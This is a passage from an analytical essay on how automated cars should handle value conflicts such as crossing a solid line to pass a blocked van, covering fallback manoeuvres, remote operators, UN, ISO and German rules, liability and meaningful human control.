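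The drawback is that passengers would also be choosing for people who cannot use the knob. Liao and colleagues point out that, as pedestrians, people prefer cars that would sacrifice one passenger to save several pedestrians, but they would rather not buy such a car. A similar conflict can arise over small delays. If passing the van saves the passenger two minutes but delays six oncoming drivers by 30 seconds each, the drivers lose three minutes in total, which a setting that favours the passenger would ignore. A reasonable restriction would let passengers set what mainly affects themselves, such as comfort or an acceptable delay, but not the risks to others.

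### Principles for ordinary driving

Suryana and colleagues tried to derive principles from what specialists consider relevant. Of the 35 people they invited, 18 agreed to be interviewed. Seven were based in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in the United Kingdom and one in Israel. From the answers, the researchers identified 13 categories of reasons, including legal compliance, fairness, efficiency, comfort, emissions and timely takeover warnings.

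In the scene with the cyclist and the double yellow lines, Suryana and colleagues separated what the specialists thought the car would do from what they thought it should do. Only one, the only legal specialist, said it should stay behind the cyclist. Several others thought it should overtake, because following slowly would frustrate drivers, disrupt traffic or make the cyclist uneasy. The questions were mainly about what the car would do, so only some of the 18 specialists volunteered a view on what it should do. The other 17 therefore did not necessarily all favour overtaking.

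Five specialists described the human driver taking control to overtake, which suggests that a strict rulebook may not eliminate handovers in a car with a steering wheel. If the car does not cross the line, an impatient driver can take over and cross it. The driver then resolves the conflict without having received a warning or an explanation.

Suryana and colleagues propose three guidelines. Cars should always put safety first. They should favour pragmatic actions when strict compliance would block legitimate values such as comfort or efficiency, as long as safety is fully maintained. They should also obey the law by default, with carefully limited exceptions when a rule conflicts with a more important value.

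At the van, these guidelines would probably allow the car to cross if the oncoming lane is clear for long enough. But crossing always adds some risk, so "fully maintained" has to mean that the risk is below some threshold, which the guidelines do not give. In the interviews, some specialists also thought safety required staying behind the cyclist, while others thought it required keeping traffic moving. Suryana and colleagues take this disagreement as evidence that fixed rankings are hard to implement, and caution that their guidelines still need testing in other cultures and driving situations.

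### Unforeseen cases and disputed rankings

No list of rules written in advance will cover every situation. Goodall illustrates this with Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human. Read literally, it would forbid a car from braking sharply to avoid a crash, because the passengers might suffer whiplash. Engineers can add exceptions, but new road layouts and freak accidents will keep producing new cases. Liao and colleagues accept that stakeholders must predict the sensitive situations, but reply that legislators have the same problem and amend the law when a new danger appears. Developers, they argue, can amend a module's norms in the same way. Such amendments can help cars that meet the situation later, but not the first car to meet it.

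Roff (2018) argues in *The folly of trolleys* that a car makes a sequence of decisions under uncertainty, while most dilemmas on paper present one choice with known results. At 200 metres, it is uncertain whether the van will stay, and the information the car gets depends on whether it slows down. A ranking of final outcomes can guide these decisions only if it is combined with probabilities.

People also disagree about the ranking itself. Roff argues that mathematics cannot help unless someone already knows the right answer, and that opinion surveys show only what people think. Jiminy addresses this by including several stakeholders, but its last method still has to rank them, and somebody has to write that ranking. For deciding when cars may cross a solid line, though, the lack of philosophical agreement may matter less than Roff suggests. Societies settle many disputed questions by a procedure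 that most people accept, and a public rule on crossing could be legitimate even if some drivers think it mistaken.

The case for software is strongest when time is short. Goodall argues that a computer can compare ways of crashing much faster and more precisely than a person, who is limited by stress and a narrow field of view. In a case like the dog's, a choice made calmly in advance is probably better than a startled swerve. Software with fixed rules also treats identical cases identically, whereas two operators might disagree about the same van. But that consistency also applies to mistakes. The agent's wrong answer in Austin sent one Waymo car past a school bus, while the same error in a module could affect every car in the fleet until the company corrected it.

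Dennis and Fisher suggest that a module that adapts to its users' values could check each new ranking it learns against standard scenarios and flag preferences that seem to conflict with ordinary ethics. This would prevent a passenger who repeatedly told the car to hurry from gradually teaching it to frighten cyclists.

### When the module cannot decide either

Jiminy can end up with several equally good recommendations, or none. Liao and colleagues offer two ways to handle this. The module can leave the available actions unconstrained and let the machine choose, or it can pass on the obligations from as large a group of compatible results as possible. In a car, the first option would remove the module's limits on the planner exactly when the stakeholders' norms disagree most. In the van example, the planner could then cross the solid line because the module had failed to decide whether crossing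 was allowed.

A value-aligned operational design domain (VODD) could prevent this by treating the module's failure to decide as an exit condition that sends the conflict to a person. But this second handover takes time. At a steady 20 metres per second, the remote operator had at most 4.75 seconds to decide about the van, and any time the module used first would reduce that. The car could instead contact the operator while the module is still working, and withdraw the request if the module reaches an answer within its scope. That would create some needless requests, which matters if the operators already have a queue. In the case of the dog, there is no time for a second handover, so if the module cannot choose, the car is left with whatever manoeuvre it has already prepared.

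## What does the vehicle do if no answer arrives?

If nobody settles the conflict in time, the vehicle starts what Rakow and colleagues call a "best-effort manoeuvre", a predefined action that limits the harm. They do not specify what the manoeuvre consists of or whether it must be ready before the vehicle sends its request. It probably should be ready by then, because the connection can fail as soon as the vehicle sends the request.

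The closest thing in use today to a best-effort manoeuvre is the minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings a vehicle to a minimal risk condition after a technical failure or an unanswered takeover request. A best-effort manoeuvre can be the same stop, but it can also keep the car driving, as when the car at the blocked lane takes the side road without waiting any longer for the operator. A minimal risk manoeuvre can succeed without settling the value conflict, as when the car stops safely behind the van.

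### Minimal risk manoeuvres in standards and regulation

The international standard ISO 23793 sorts minimal risk manoeuvres into types. As the names suggest, a car making a straight stop (type 1) only brakes, while a car making an in-lane stop (type 2) also steers to stay in its lane. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the first part of the standard, gives minimum requirements and tests for these two types. ISO is preparing a second part on type 3, in which the car stops on the road shoulder.

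The first part does not specify what should trigger a manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible causes. A designer could therefore use the same stops when a value conflict gets no answer.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets time limits for automated lane keeping, a level 3 system for motorways. The version that took effect in January 2023 contains these:

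| Step | Limit |
|---|---|
| Takeover request for an unplanned event | As soon as the system detects the event |
| More insistent request | At most 4 seconds later |
| Start of the minimal risk manoeuvre | At least 10 seconds after the request, or at once after a severe failure |
| Lane change towards a safer stopping place | Normally not in the first 3 seconds of the manoeuvre |
| Braking during the manoeuvre | Normally no harder than 4 m/s² |
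| Braking that counts as an emergency manoeuvre | Harder than 5 m/s² |

A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 200 metres during the ten seconds and another 50 while braking at 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the total is about 520 metres. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car has to issue the request early enough to stop before reaching it.

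If a van is stopped 200 metres ahead, the car doesn't have enough room to complete the whole sequence at full speed. But it may slow down during the ten seconds, and it must always be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle. It would therefore stop behind the van as part of ordinary driving, while the takeover request is still running.

The regulation covers only roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions and are closed to pedestrians and cyclists, so it doesn't apply to the van in the running example. Its rules still illustrate a problem with using a fallback designed for technical failures to handle value conflicts. When the manoeuvre ends, the system switches itself off, and the car must not move again without manual input. That is sensible after a radar failure, but after a value conflict it would mean that the car couldn't act on an operator's permission that arrived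 ten seconds late. A best-effort stop should leave the automated driving system (ADS) running as long as nothing is broken.

### Ranking the options by risk

A planner can rank its fallbacks with Goodall's formula, which weights the severity of each outcome by its probability. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) takes an example from a patent, in which an automated car has stopped behind a large truck at an intersection. Moving into the left lane would give it a better view of the traffic light, at a small risk of hitting a car in its blind spot. The patent's list of bad events puts inconveniences on the same scale as crashes. Spoiling a right turn, for example, has a magnitude of 50 and a probability of 100% if the turn is planned.

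For the blocked lane, the crash risks might look like this, in invented units:

| Fallback | At the van | Risk of the manoeuvre | Added risk per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue slowly | Approach at walking pace in case the van leaves | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Stop in the lane | Stop behind the van with hazard lights on | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Stop at the roadside | Pull onto the verge | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Leave the road at the next safe place | Turn into the side road and park | 1.2 | 0 |

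Continuing slowly is best if the wait will last less than half a minute. Stopping in the lane is best for waits of up to about two and a half minutes, and stopping on the verge for waits of up to eight. For longer waits, the car should park in the side road. The ranking depends on the expected wait, which was already uncertain when the car first detected the van.

Real stopping places compare in a similar way, though nobody seems to have measured their risks reliably. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) consider a stop in a motorway lane unsafe in most cases and a stop on the hard shoulder usually the least risky. The difference is smaller in towns, because traffic is slower and drivers are more used to stationary cars. They also list ways in which moving to a better place can go wrong. A faulty car may swerve into the next lane, or the remote operator guiding it may lose the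 connection halfway. Their detailed scenarios come from two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, so they are useful as a checklist but don't measure risk.

A stop also affects the people behind. Suppose another car is following 24 metres back at the same 20 metres per second, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the automated car brakes at 4 m/s², the follower has to brake at about 4.5 m/s² to avoid hitting it. If the automated car brakes at 8 m/s², the follower would have to brake at 10.5 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) describe a similar earlier simulation, in which a remotely driven car lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line. Under the simulation's assumptions, braking this way could be unsafe.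 They argue that a manoeuvre should be called "minimal risk" only if the vehicle takes its surroundings into account.

Even when a vehicle stops without a crash, other traffic takes time to recover. *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) compared a faulty vehicle that braked in its lane with one that left the lane to brake. The remaining vehicles took longer to close the gap when the faulty vehicle braked in its lane.

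Even the lowest-risk option available may be too risky. Kröger and Brettin describe cases in which an operator has to choose between leaving the car in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk. Their most radical suggestion is to shrink the operational design domain (ODD) to exclude places where the car's only possible stop would be unacceptable, even if it could drive there well.

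### Stopping as a choice between values

Stopping favors some values over others, though a risk ranking can make it look neutral. A car that stops at the blocked lane puts the traffic rule above the passenger's appointment and the time of everyone behind it, which may well be the right priority.

Now suppose the van has broken down inside a road tunnel. A car that stops behind it still obeys the solid line, but a queue builds up in a place with few ways out, and a fire in the van would put those people in far more danger than on an open road. Crossing the line is also more dangerous in a tunnel, because an oncoming driver has no verge to steer onto. If word of the blockage reaches the car in time, it can stop before the entrance and send its question from there. This is Kröger and Brettin's suggestion on a small scale, since the car avoids entering a place where it has no acceptable way to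 wait.

The third case begins like the ordinary one, with the car waiting behind the van on an open road. After a minute, an ambulance comes up behind it. Waiting now delays a patient's treatment, and the ranking that favoured waiting was not designed for this situation. In the San Francisco power cut, one stopped robotaxi held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. The United Nations rules for motorways let an automated car leave its lane to make way for emergency vehicles where national rules or common practice require it. But once the car has completed its minimal risk manoeuvre, its system is switched off, so someone on board would have to move it. On a motorway, a driver is there to do that. A robotaxi with no driver needs a fallback that it can revise when the situation changes, and the reasons to move must include letting an ambulance through.

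### A fallback that made things worse

The tunnel and ambulance examples show why a vehicle shouldn't stop too readily, but moving too readily can also cause harm. The best-documented example is a crash in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and she ended up underneath it. The car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) as it tried to pull over. She survived with severe injuries.

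Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the company's software made the car either pull over out of traffic or stay where it was, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case, the software misclassified the crash as a side collision and made the car pull over. The engineering firm Exponent, hired by General Motors to analyze the crash, found three errors behind the movement, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car had failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and got its own position wrong.

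Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, assembled a timeline from the company-commissioned reports:

| Time after the Cruise car hit the pedestrian | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to its cameras and microphones |
| 5.8 s | A slipping wheel makes the car begin to slow down |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good |

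The Cruise car was stationary for a twentieth of a second, which was too short for anyone to intervene. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how Cruise dealt with regulators after the incident. In the firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed in California, a remote operator recalls that the car "was already pulling over to the side". If its wheel had not slipped, the car might have driven as far as 100 feet.

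The car moved because its software misread the scene, not because it had passed on a value conflict and was waiting for an answer. With a correct reading, it would have stayed put. But the fallback still contained a trade-off. Cruise says its purpose is to minimise safety risks "and other disruption", so it involved balancing a clear road against the danger of moving after a crash. Koopman suspects that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have pushed the designers towards moving, though the reports do not establish this.

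Koopman recommends that after any collision the car wait briefly for remote assistance, and not move until it has located every nearby pedestrian and cyclist, including anyone underneath it. A ten-second wait would have given the remote staff at least five seconds while the car stood still. That might not have been enough for them to understand a slightly delayed picture, but it would have hardly affected other traffic. Cruise instead changed the software so that a car in the same situation would stay still. It estimated that, without the change, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles.

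The crash suggests that a car should need stronger evidence to move again after stopping than it needed to stop, because a car that wrongly stays put can usually still move later. Moving may still be safer if the car has stopped in a fast motorway lane.

### Late and incomplete answers

Suppose the car approaches the van at a steady 20 metres per second. It triggers its brakes at the last possible moment, 6.75 seconds after detecting the van, and receives permission to pass at 7 seconds. The van is then 60 metres away, but the lane change needs 85 metres including the safety margin, so the car has to finish its stop.

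A designer could have the car treat every late answer as a new instruction. The car would check whether it can still carry out the answer safely from where it is, and otherwise complete the fallback. Once stopped, it would ask again, because permission to pass at speed may not cover pulling out from a standstill. It should also avoid switching back and forth because, as Kröger and Brettin point out, a stationary car that suddenly moves can confuse drivers who expect it to stay.

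The existing rules are stricter. Under the United Nations regulation, a minimal risk manoeuvre ends only when the car stops or the driver deactivates the system, so advice alone cannot interrupt it. ISO 23793 does provide for changing from one type of stop to another, which could accommodate a late answer such as "use the verge" more easily than "carry on past the van".

The operator might permit the crossing, but the connection drops before the conditions come through. The safest rule is for the car to act on a permission only if it arrives in full, but to obey a refusal even if part of it is missing. The connection may also fail when the car is already alongside the van. Stopping there would leave the car in the oncoming lane, so once it has begun to cross, the permission should last until it is back on its own side.

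That works only if the ADS can finish the manoeuvre without help. Brettin and colleagues describe a car that calls an operator because roadworks are outside its ODD, then loses the connection halfway through. The operator can no longer control it, and the ADS may be unable to make a proper minimal risk manoeuvre in a place it was not designed for. They propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can reach an adequate stop by itself. For value conflicts, this condition is less demanding than it sounds, since the car in the value-conflict example is inside its ODD throughout.

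### A driver who grabs the wheel

A driver who ignores the question may feel the car braking and seize the wheel to get past the van. The United Nations regulation covers this case fairly completely, at least for motorways. The driver can override the steering only by pushing the wheel with more than a set force and for longer than a set time, so bumping it with a knee doesn't count. The threshold depends partly on whether the driver is attentive, which the car assesses by checking whether they are looking at the road or mirrors, or have turned their head towards the driving task. During a minimal risk manoeuvre, the system also hands over control if the driver takes hold of the wheel in response and is attentive.

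The regulation also covers partial responses. If a driver brakes harder than the system but has no hand on the wheel, the car follows the driver's braking, keeps steering and issues a takeover request. Switching on the indicator also triggers a request. A driver who signals left at the van has shown what they want to do but has not yet taken responsibility for doing it, so it makes sense for the car to ask them to take over.

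The car may weaken or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision. It has no similar power to stop a driver from breaking a traffic rule. In the blocked-lane case, an attentive driver would therefore decide whether crossing the solid line is justified, but the car could still stop them from steering into an oncoming lorry. The car should keep the same power to prevent a collision when a remote operator gives permission to cross.

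These are requirements for manufacturers, not findings about how drivers behave. An experiment could test them by having a simulated car begin its fallback behind a van and recording how many drivers intervene, when, and whether they check the oncoming lane first.

### Two recipients who disagree

If a car consults both the person in the driver's seat and a remote operator, one might answer "pass" and the other "wait". No study seems to have tested how a vehicle should handle conflicting answers, so a designer has to choose among rules on their merits.

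If the operator and passenger give different answers, the vehicle should follow the one named as the authority for that decision in the value-aligned operational design domain (VODD) and treat the other as an adviser. For example, the operator might decide whether the car may cross the solid line, and the passenger might decide how much delay is acceptable. Following whichever answer arrives first is simple, but it favors the person who spent the least time thinking. Following the more cautious answer works at the van, where waiting is easy to undo, but fails when an ambulance is behind the car, because people can reasonably disagree about which answer is more cautious.

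Disagreements about facts need to be handled separately from conflicts over values. Someone at the scene can often see what a camera misses, so the car should respond to a bystander's or passenger's warning of danger even if that person has no authority over the trade-off. After the Cruise crash, rescuers used the car's communication link to ask the remote staff to keep it still while they freed the pedestrian. It was clear that the car should not move, whether or not the rescuers had more authority than the operator.

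In a car with a steering wheel, naming the operator as the authority has limited force, because the driver can still take over.

### Has the default already decided?

A default that applies whenever time runs out can end up settling most conflicts. Suppose operators take 20 seconds on average to reply, with a constant chance of a reply in each second:

| Situation at the van | Time to decide | Conflicts settled by the default |
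|---|---|---|
| Steady 20 m/s | 4.75 s | 79% |
| Slowing to 10 m/s | 12 s | 55% |
| Stopped, with a 50-second limit | 50 s | 8% |

In the case of the dog, the figure is 100%. If a company sends a question and allows under five seconds for the answer, its engineers are making about four in five of the decisions, even though it has a consultation procedure on paper. The company could also get the outcome it prefers by shortening the time limit, without changing who is officially in charge.

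A stopped car can still cross the solid line later, which is a good reason to prefer stopping when nothing else separates the options. But delay harms some values more than others. A ten-minute wait doesn't weaken the rule against crossing the line, but the passenger may miss an appointment, or a patient in an ambulance may get much worse. Waiting by default is therefore in effect a decision against whatever delay harms most, and the harm grows the longer the car waits.

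Another reply is that somebody has to choose a default and there is nothing wrong with choosing one openly. That seems right, but it means designers should choose it as carefully as if nobody were ever going to answer. They can also check the default against the answers that do arrive. Suppose a car that keeps its speed sends 1,000 requests, of which 210 get an answer in time, and operators permit the crossing in 126 of those, or 60%. If the default is to wait, operators would probably have chosen differently in about 470 of the other 790 cases. This estimate assumes that the unanswered cases resemble the answered ones, but they may not, because operators answer most slowly during floods and power cuts, when the usual answer may be wrong.

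## Who has the authority to decide, and who answers for the outcome?

Laws that specify who may decide and who is liable for the result can limit how much a company decides through its default settings. German law specifies both for a case almost identical to the blocked-lane example.

### German law at the solid line

Germany's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Road Traffic Act; Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909) has allowed level 4 vehicles in approved areas since 2021, under sections 1d to 1l. Instead of a driver, these vehicles have a human "technical supervisor" who can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres from outside the vehicle.

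Section 1e covers a vehicle that could continue its trip only by breaking traffic law. The procedure has four steps:

1. The vehicle stops in the safest place possible and switches on its hazard lights.
2. It proposes one or more manoeuvres and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge them.
3. The supervisor decides whether to approve a manoeuvre.
4. The vehicle carries out the manoeuvre by itself.

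If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger anyone, the vehicle must refuse and stay in, or return to, its safe stopped state. It must also stop if it loses its radio link. At the van, the car would therefore stop, propose crossing the line and stay where it was until someone answered.

The federal government's bill behind these rules, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), uses the same example. A stationary obstacle blocks one lane of a two-lane road with a solid line, and human drivers go round it one after another after checking for oncoming traffic. The government expected that automated vehicles would not at first be able to handle every such situation. The bill's other examples are passing a traffic light stuck on red and driving slowly to the next lay-by so that passengers can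 get out.

The German approach differs from the scheme Rakow and colleagues propose mainly in timing. The German government expected the vehicle to have stopped safely before the supervisor decides, so the vehicle doesn't need to calculate the last point at which it could hand over the decision. The vehicle must still handle sudden events itself, so the supervisor would have no part in the decision in the case of the dog.

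The procedure also covers fewer conflicts. It starts only if the vehicle cannot continue lawfully, so a car with a side road available would take that instead. The manufacturer still settles conflicts that never reach the supervisor, such as a choice between saving fuel and arriving on time, or a lawful overtake that frightens a cyclist.

### How much does the supervisor decide?

Under section 1f, the supervisor must assess a proposed manoeuvre and approve it if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre does not endanger road safety. Parliament added the safety condition, which lets the supervisor refuse a dangerous manoeuvre. The original bill would have required approval as soon as the vehicle had displayed the manoeuvre and supplied enough data.

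Read literally, the law gives the supervisor no power to refuse a safe crossing of a solid line. A supervisor who thinks vehicles should not cross a solid line even on an empty road would still have to approve the crossing. The duty is the same whether the passenger would otherwise lose two minutes or two hours. The legislature has in effect already ranked the goals, with safety first, continuing the trip second and the rule about the line third. The supervisor mostly has to judge whether the crossing is safe, which is largely a question of fact.

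This makes the supervisor's job easier, and it makes the decision more legitimate because an elected parliament made the ranking. It also means German law leaves less of the value conflict to the supervisor than it first appears to.

The effect of approval on the traffic rule is less clear. According to the Bundesregierung, the supervisor approves a manoeuvre that would ordinarily break a rule, such as using the oncoming lane to pass a crashed car, as permissible in the specific situation. On this view, the supervisor recognises that the situation is an exception to the rule, rather than suspending the rule. A court might later disagree, and the explanation attached to the bill does not settle who would then answer for the offence.

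The authority that approves the operating area also has a say. The government says that places where a vehicle cannot follow the traffic rules are unsuitable as operating areas, and gives level crossings without barriers as a possible example. An authority could likewise exclude a street where vans block the lane every morning.

### A named person or a company?

The supervisor must be a natural person. The government ruled out institutions because it feared that a company's internal organisation could interfere with the supervisor's duties. One person may supervise several vehicles and need not watch them constantly, but must always be ready to respond.

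The digital industry association Bitkom argues in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that companies should also be able to serve as technical supervisors, with clearly assigned roles for their staff. It expects this to make large fleets easier to run.

A good argument for Bitkom's proposal, largely separate from fleet size, is that the company decides how many supervisors are on duty and how long they have for each request. If a supervisor approves a bad crossing because 20 other cars are waiting, whoever planned the shift is partly at fault. But if only the company is named, it may be impossible to find out who looked at the camera images and why they approved the crossing. The law could make the company liable for the service and still require it to record who made each decision.

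### Dilemmas and the Ethics Commission

The Act's rules on accidents come from the German Ethics Commission's code of 2017. An automated vehicle must have a system that avoids and reduces harm. If every option causes harm, the system must give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers human lives, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics such as age or sex.

In the case of the dog in the suburban street, this probably rules out a swerve that would put the people in an oncoming car at serious risk. It doesn't determine how much damage to the car is acceptable to save the dog.

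The commission held that genuine dilemmas depend too much on the particular situation to be standardised in advance. It rejected offsetting one victim against another, although it accepted that programming a vehicle to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable. It also wanted designers to make abrupt emergency handovers to a driver almost never necessary, and vehicles to reach a safe state by themselves in an emergency. Both demands fit the findings on takeovers, which suggest that a driver who has two seconds to take over often reacts before choosing what to do.

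Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, criticise the Act for leaving out much of this detail. For instance, it does not define "personal characteristics", so if a car must hit either a person crossing legally or one crossing illegally, it is unclear whether obeying the law counts as such a characteristic. The Act also does not specify whether the number of people at risk may matter. Kriebitz and colleagues want the public sector, rather than companies, to answer these questions. The government argued in the bill that a list of individual dilemmas would always have gaps, so a general rule was more suitable.

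### Fallback users in the new UN rules

The German supervisor works with vehicles that have no driver, but the new global rules also cover vehicles in which a person may have to take over. In *The UN GTR for ADS*, the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT describes the technical regulation that accompanies draft UN Regulation No. 185. Its account distinguishes features that rely on a "fallback user", who must resume driving on request, from features that work without one.

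In the first type, the system must check that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control. This check probably includes where the user is looking. A May 2026 amendment to the draft regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), refers to gaze directed at the area relevant to the driving task. If nobody is available or the user does not respond, the vehicle brings itself to a mitigated risk condition.

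Such a check would stop the car from handing control to someone who is asleep, but it could not establish whether an attentive person has understood the conflict. A driver may be looking at the van without having noticed the solid line.

The rules may also conflict at the blocked lane. UN News reports that an ADS must perform at least as well as a competent human driver and that its manufacturer must demonstrate compliance with traffic rules. Many competent drivers would cross the line to pass the van. A regulator who judged the ADS against human drivers might accept it doing the same, while one who insisted on compliance would not.

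The draft regulation is not yet in force, because countries can object to it until the end of January 2027. According to the United Nations notice, if too few object to block it, it will take effect on the day of its adoption, except in countries that have objected or declared that they will not yet apply it. It will govern the approval of vehicles, but national law will still determine who is liable for what those vehicles do.

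### Immunity in Britain and notices in California

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 connects liability to control. When a car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is the "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for offences arising from the way the car drives, such as crossing a solid line. The company that put the car forward for authorisation answers to the regulator for its driving instead.

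The user's immunity can end after a transition demand (a takeover request), which must give them enough time to prepare and take control. Once that time is up, the user is responsible as an ordinary driver, whether or not they have taken the wheel. The car must still deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. The government has planned to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

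If a British user-in-charge takes the wheel and passes the van, the crossing is the user's own offence. If the user only answers "yes" to a prompt for permission to cross, and the car does the driving, the immunity probably still applies. The user would then have influenced the decision without answering for it in criminal law. That may be acceptable if the manufacturer remains responsible for checking that the crossing is safe and lawful, but then the user's "yes" cannot be the only safeguard.

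The United States has no comparable federal system for deciding who is responsible when a remote operator gives advice, but since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. This applies even if the car broke the rule on a remote operator's advice. That seems right, since the company chose the operator, the question the operator was asked and the software that acted on the answer.

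### Paying for harm and being at fault

Suppose the car crosses the line with approval and injures an oncoming motorcyclist. The motorcyclist needs compensation whether or not anyone deserves blame.

In Germany, the vehicle's keeper (usually its owner or operator) is strictly liable, meaning liable without having done anything wrong. *Autonomes Fahren*, a May 2026 paper by the German parliament's research service that shares its title with the 2015 collection, explains how the other people involved may be liable too:

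| Person or company | Basis of liability in Germany |
|---|---|
| Keeper | Strict liability, except in cases of force majeure, which normally exclude software faults |
| Driver at level 3 | The law presumes fault, but the driver can rebut this by proving due care |
| Technical supervisor at level 4 | Liable for a negligent or intentional breach of duty, with no presumption of fault |
| Manufacturer | Liable for a defective product, including its software under new EU rules |

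A level 3 driver must prove that they took due care, even though they may look away from the road and then have a few seconds to respond. The injured person has to prove a breach of duty by a supervisor, who may have a minute to respond and a stationary car. The difference arises because the law treats whoever switches on a level 3 system as the driver, even while the system is steering, but that doesn't make it fair.

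The keeper's insurer usually pays first, and the Library of Congress (2021) notes that keepers must also take out liability insurance for the technical supervisor. According to the government, a keeper who delegates the supervisor's duties is normally liable for that person's fault. These rules protect the victim and also the supervisor, who could otherwise lose everything they own over a single mistake.

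They are less effective at passing the cost on to a manufacturer whose software caused the crash. According to *Autonomes Fahren*, insurers' claims against manufacturers often fail because the systems are complex and outsiders have limited access to the data. The new EU product liability directive, which member states must bring into national law by 9 December 2026, should make it easier for injured people to prove a defect. In the van example, they might have to show that the car overlooked the motorcyclist or sent the supervisor an outdated image.

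### What counts as meaningful human control?

A human can approve a manoeuvre without having much control over it. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for "meaningful human control", which they called tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts of the situation. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

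A car stopped behind a delivery van meets the tracking condition if its behaviour changes when the reasons change. It might wait during an ordinary delivery but seek approval to pass at once if an ambulance comes up behind. A car that always stops and ignores the ambulance fails the condition, even if a supervisor is formally in charge.

The car satisfies the tracing condition if, for example, a trained supervisor understands how far its sensors reach and knows that the decision to cross is theirs. A startled driver who grabs the wheel may meet neither requirement. The condition is also not met if an operator truthfully confirms that the lane is blocked without knowing that the software will treat this as permission to cross.

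These conditions don't require a person to approve every decision. A public rule about crossing solid lines could satisfy both if it reflected the relevant reasons and the officials who wrote it understood what the cars would do. People can therefore exercise control through the rule, which weakens the case for consulting someone each time. Allowing this kind of control also makes the conditions hard to test, because almost any system's behaviour can be traced to some designer. It is more useful to check whether that designer could foresee this kind of case and had the power to change the outcome.

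### The person nearest the crash

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas the person who takes the blame protects the system and the company behind it.

In March 2018, an automated Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The safety operator in the driver's seat had been looking at a phone. American crash investigators named the operator's inattention as the immediate cause, but also found that Uber had supervised its operators poorly and that the software was not designed to expect pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the operator,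 who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The operator was partly to blame, because watching the road was the job. But the company had designed a job that people do badly, since attention tends to drift when a machine usually drives without trouble. The case also involved no conflict between values, and the car never sent the operator a question.

Handing value conflicts to humans could create moral crumple zones more directly. A manufacturer could send every awkward decision to the driver or an operator, record the answer and later use it as evidence that a human was responsible. The agent in Austin who gave the wrong answer about the school bus might seem the obvious person to blame, although somebody else had worded the question and programmed the car to act on the reply.

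### Can a few seconds make someone responsible?

It seems unfair to blame somebody for a choice unless they knew it was theirs, could find out the relevant facts and had time to weigh them. They also needed at least two real options. A manufacturer could test each handover against these conditions before using it:

| Recipient | Knew the choice was theirs | Had the facts | Had time to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
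| Driver who gets a takeover request at full speed | Perhaps not | Probably not | Barely |
| Driver whose car has already stopped | Yes, if the message is clear | After looking around | Yes |
| Operator with a full message and a minute to answer | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Operator who confirms only that the lane is blocked | No | No | Yes |

Suppose the car keeps travelling at 20 metres per second and issues a takeover request after three seconds, once it calculates that the van is very likely to stay. To stop at the planned rate, it has to trigger the brakes 3.75 seconds after the request. An average takeover lasts about 2.7 seconds, which leaves the driver roughly one second to weigh the traffic rule against the appointment. The slowest drivers would still be getting ready to take over when the car had to brake.

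It would be unreasonable to treat whatever these drivers do as a considered choice, but they may still be responsible for not being ready to drive. Under German law, a level 3 driver may turn away from the traffic but has to remain alert enough to take over without delay. A driver who has fallen asleep has broken that duty before the van appears. It is fair to blame them for being asleep, but not to treat their panicked swerve as a judgement about whether to cross a solid line.

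Courts hold human drivers responsible for decisions they make in a second or two, and a company might argue that the driver of an automated car is no different. But an ordinary driver has been watching the road and usually chose the speed. The driver of the automated car was looking elsewhere, as the law allowed, and the car determined when they had to respond to the emergency. The more the company controls the conditions in which a driver must decide, the more of the responsibility it should keep.

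The same reasoning supports the German approach of stopping first and then consulting someone. The person consulted has time to decide, so their share of the responsibility is fairer. Stopping doesn't help if the stop is harmful, as it would be in a tunnel, so the designers remain responsible for choosing a place where waiting is acceptable.

### Whose proxy is the vehicle?

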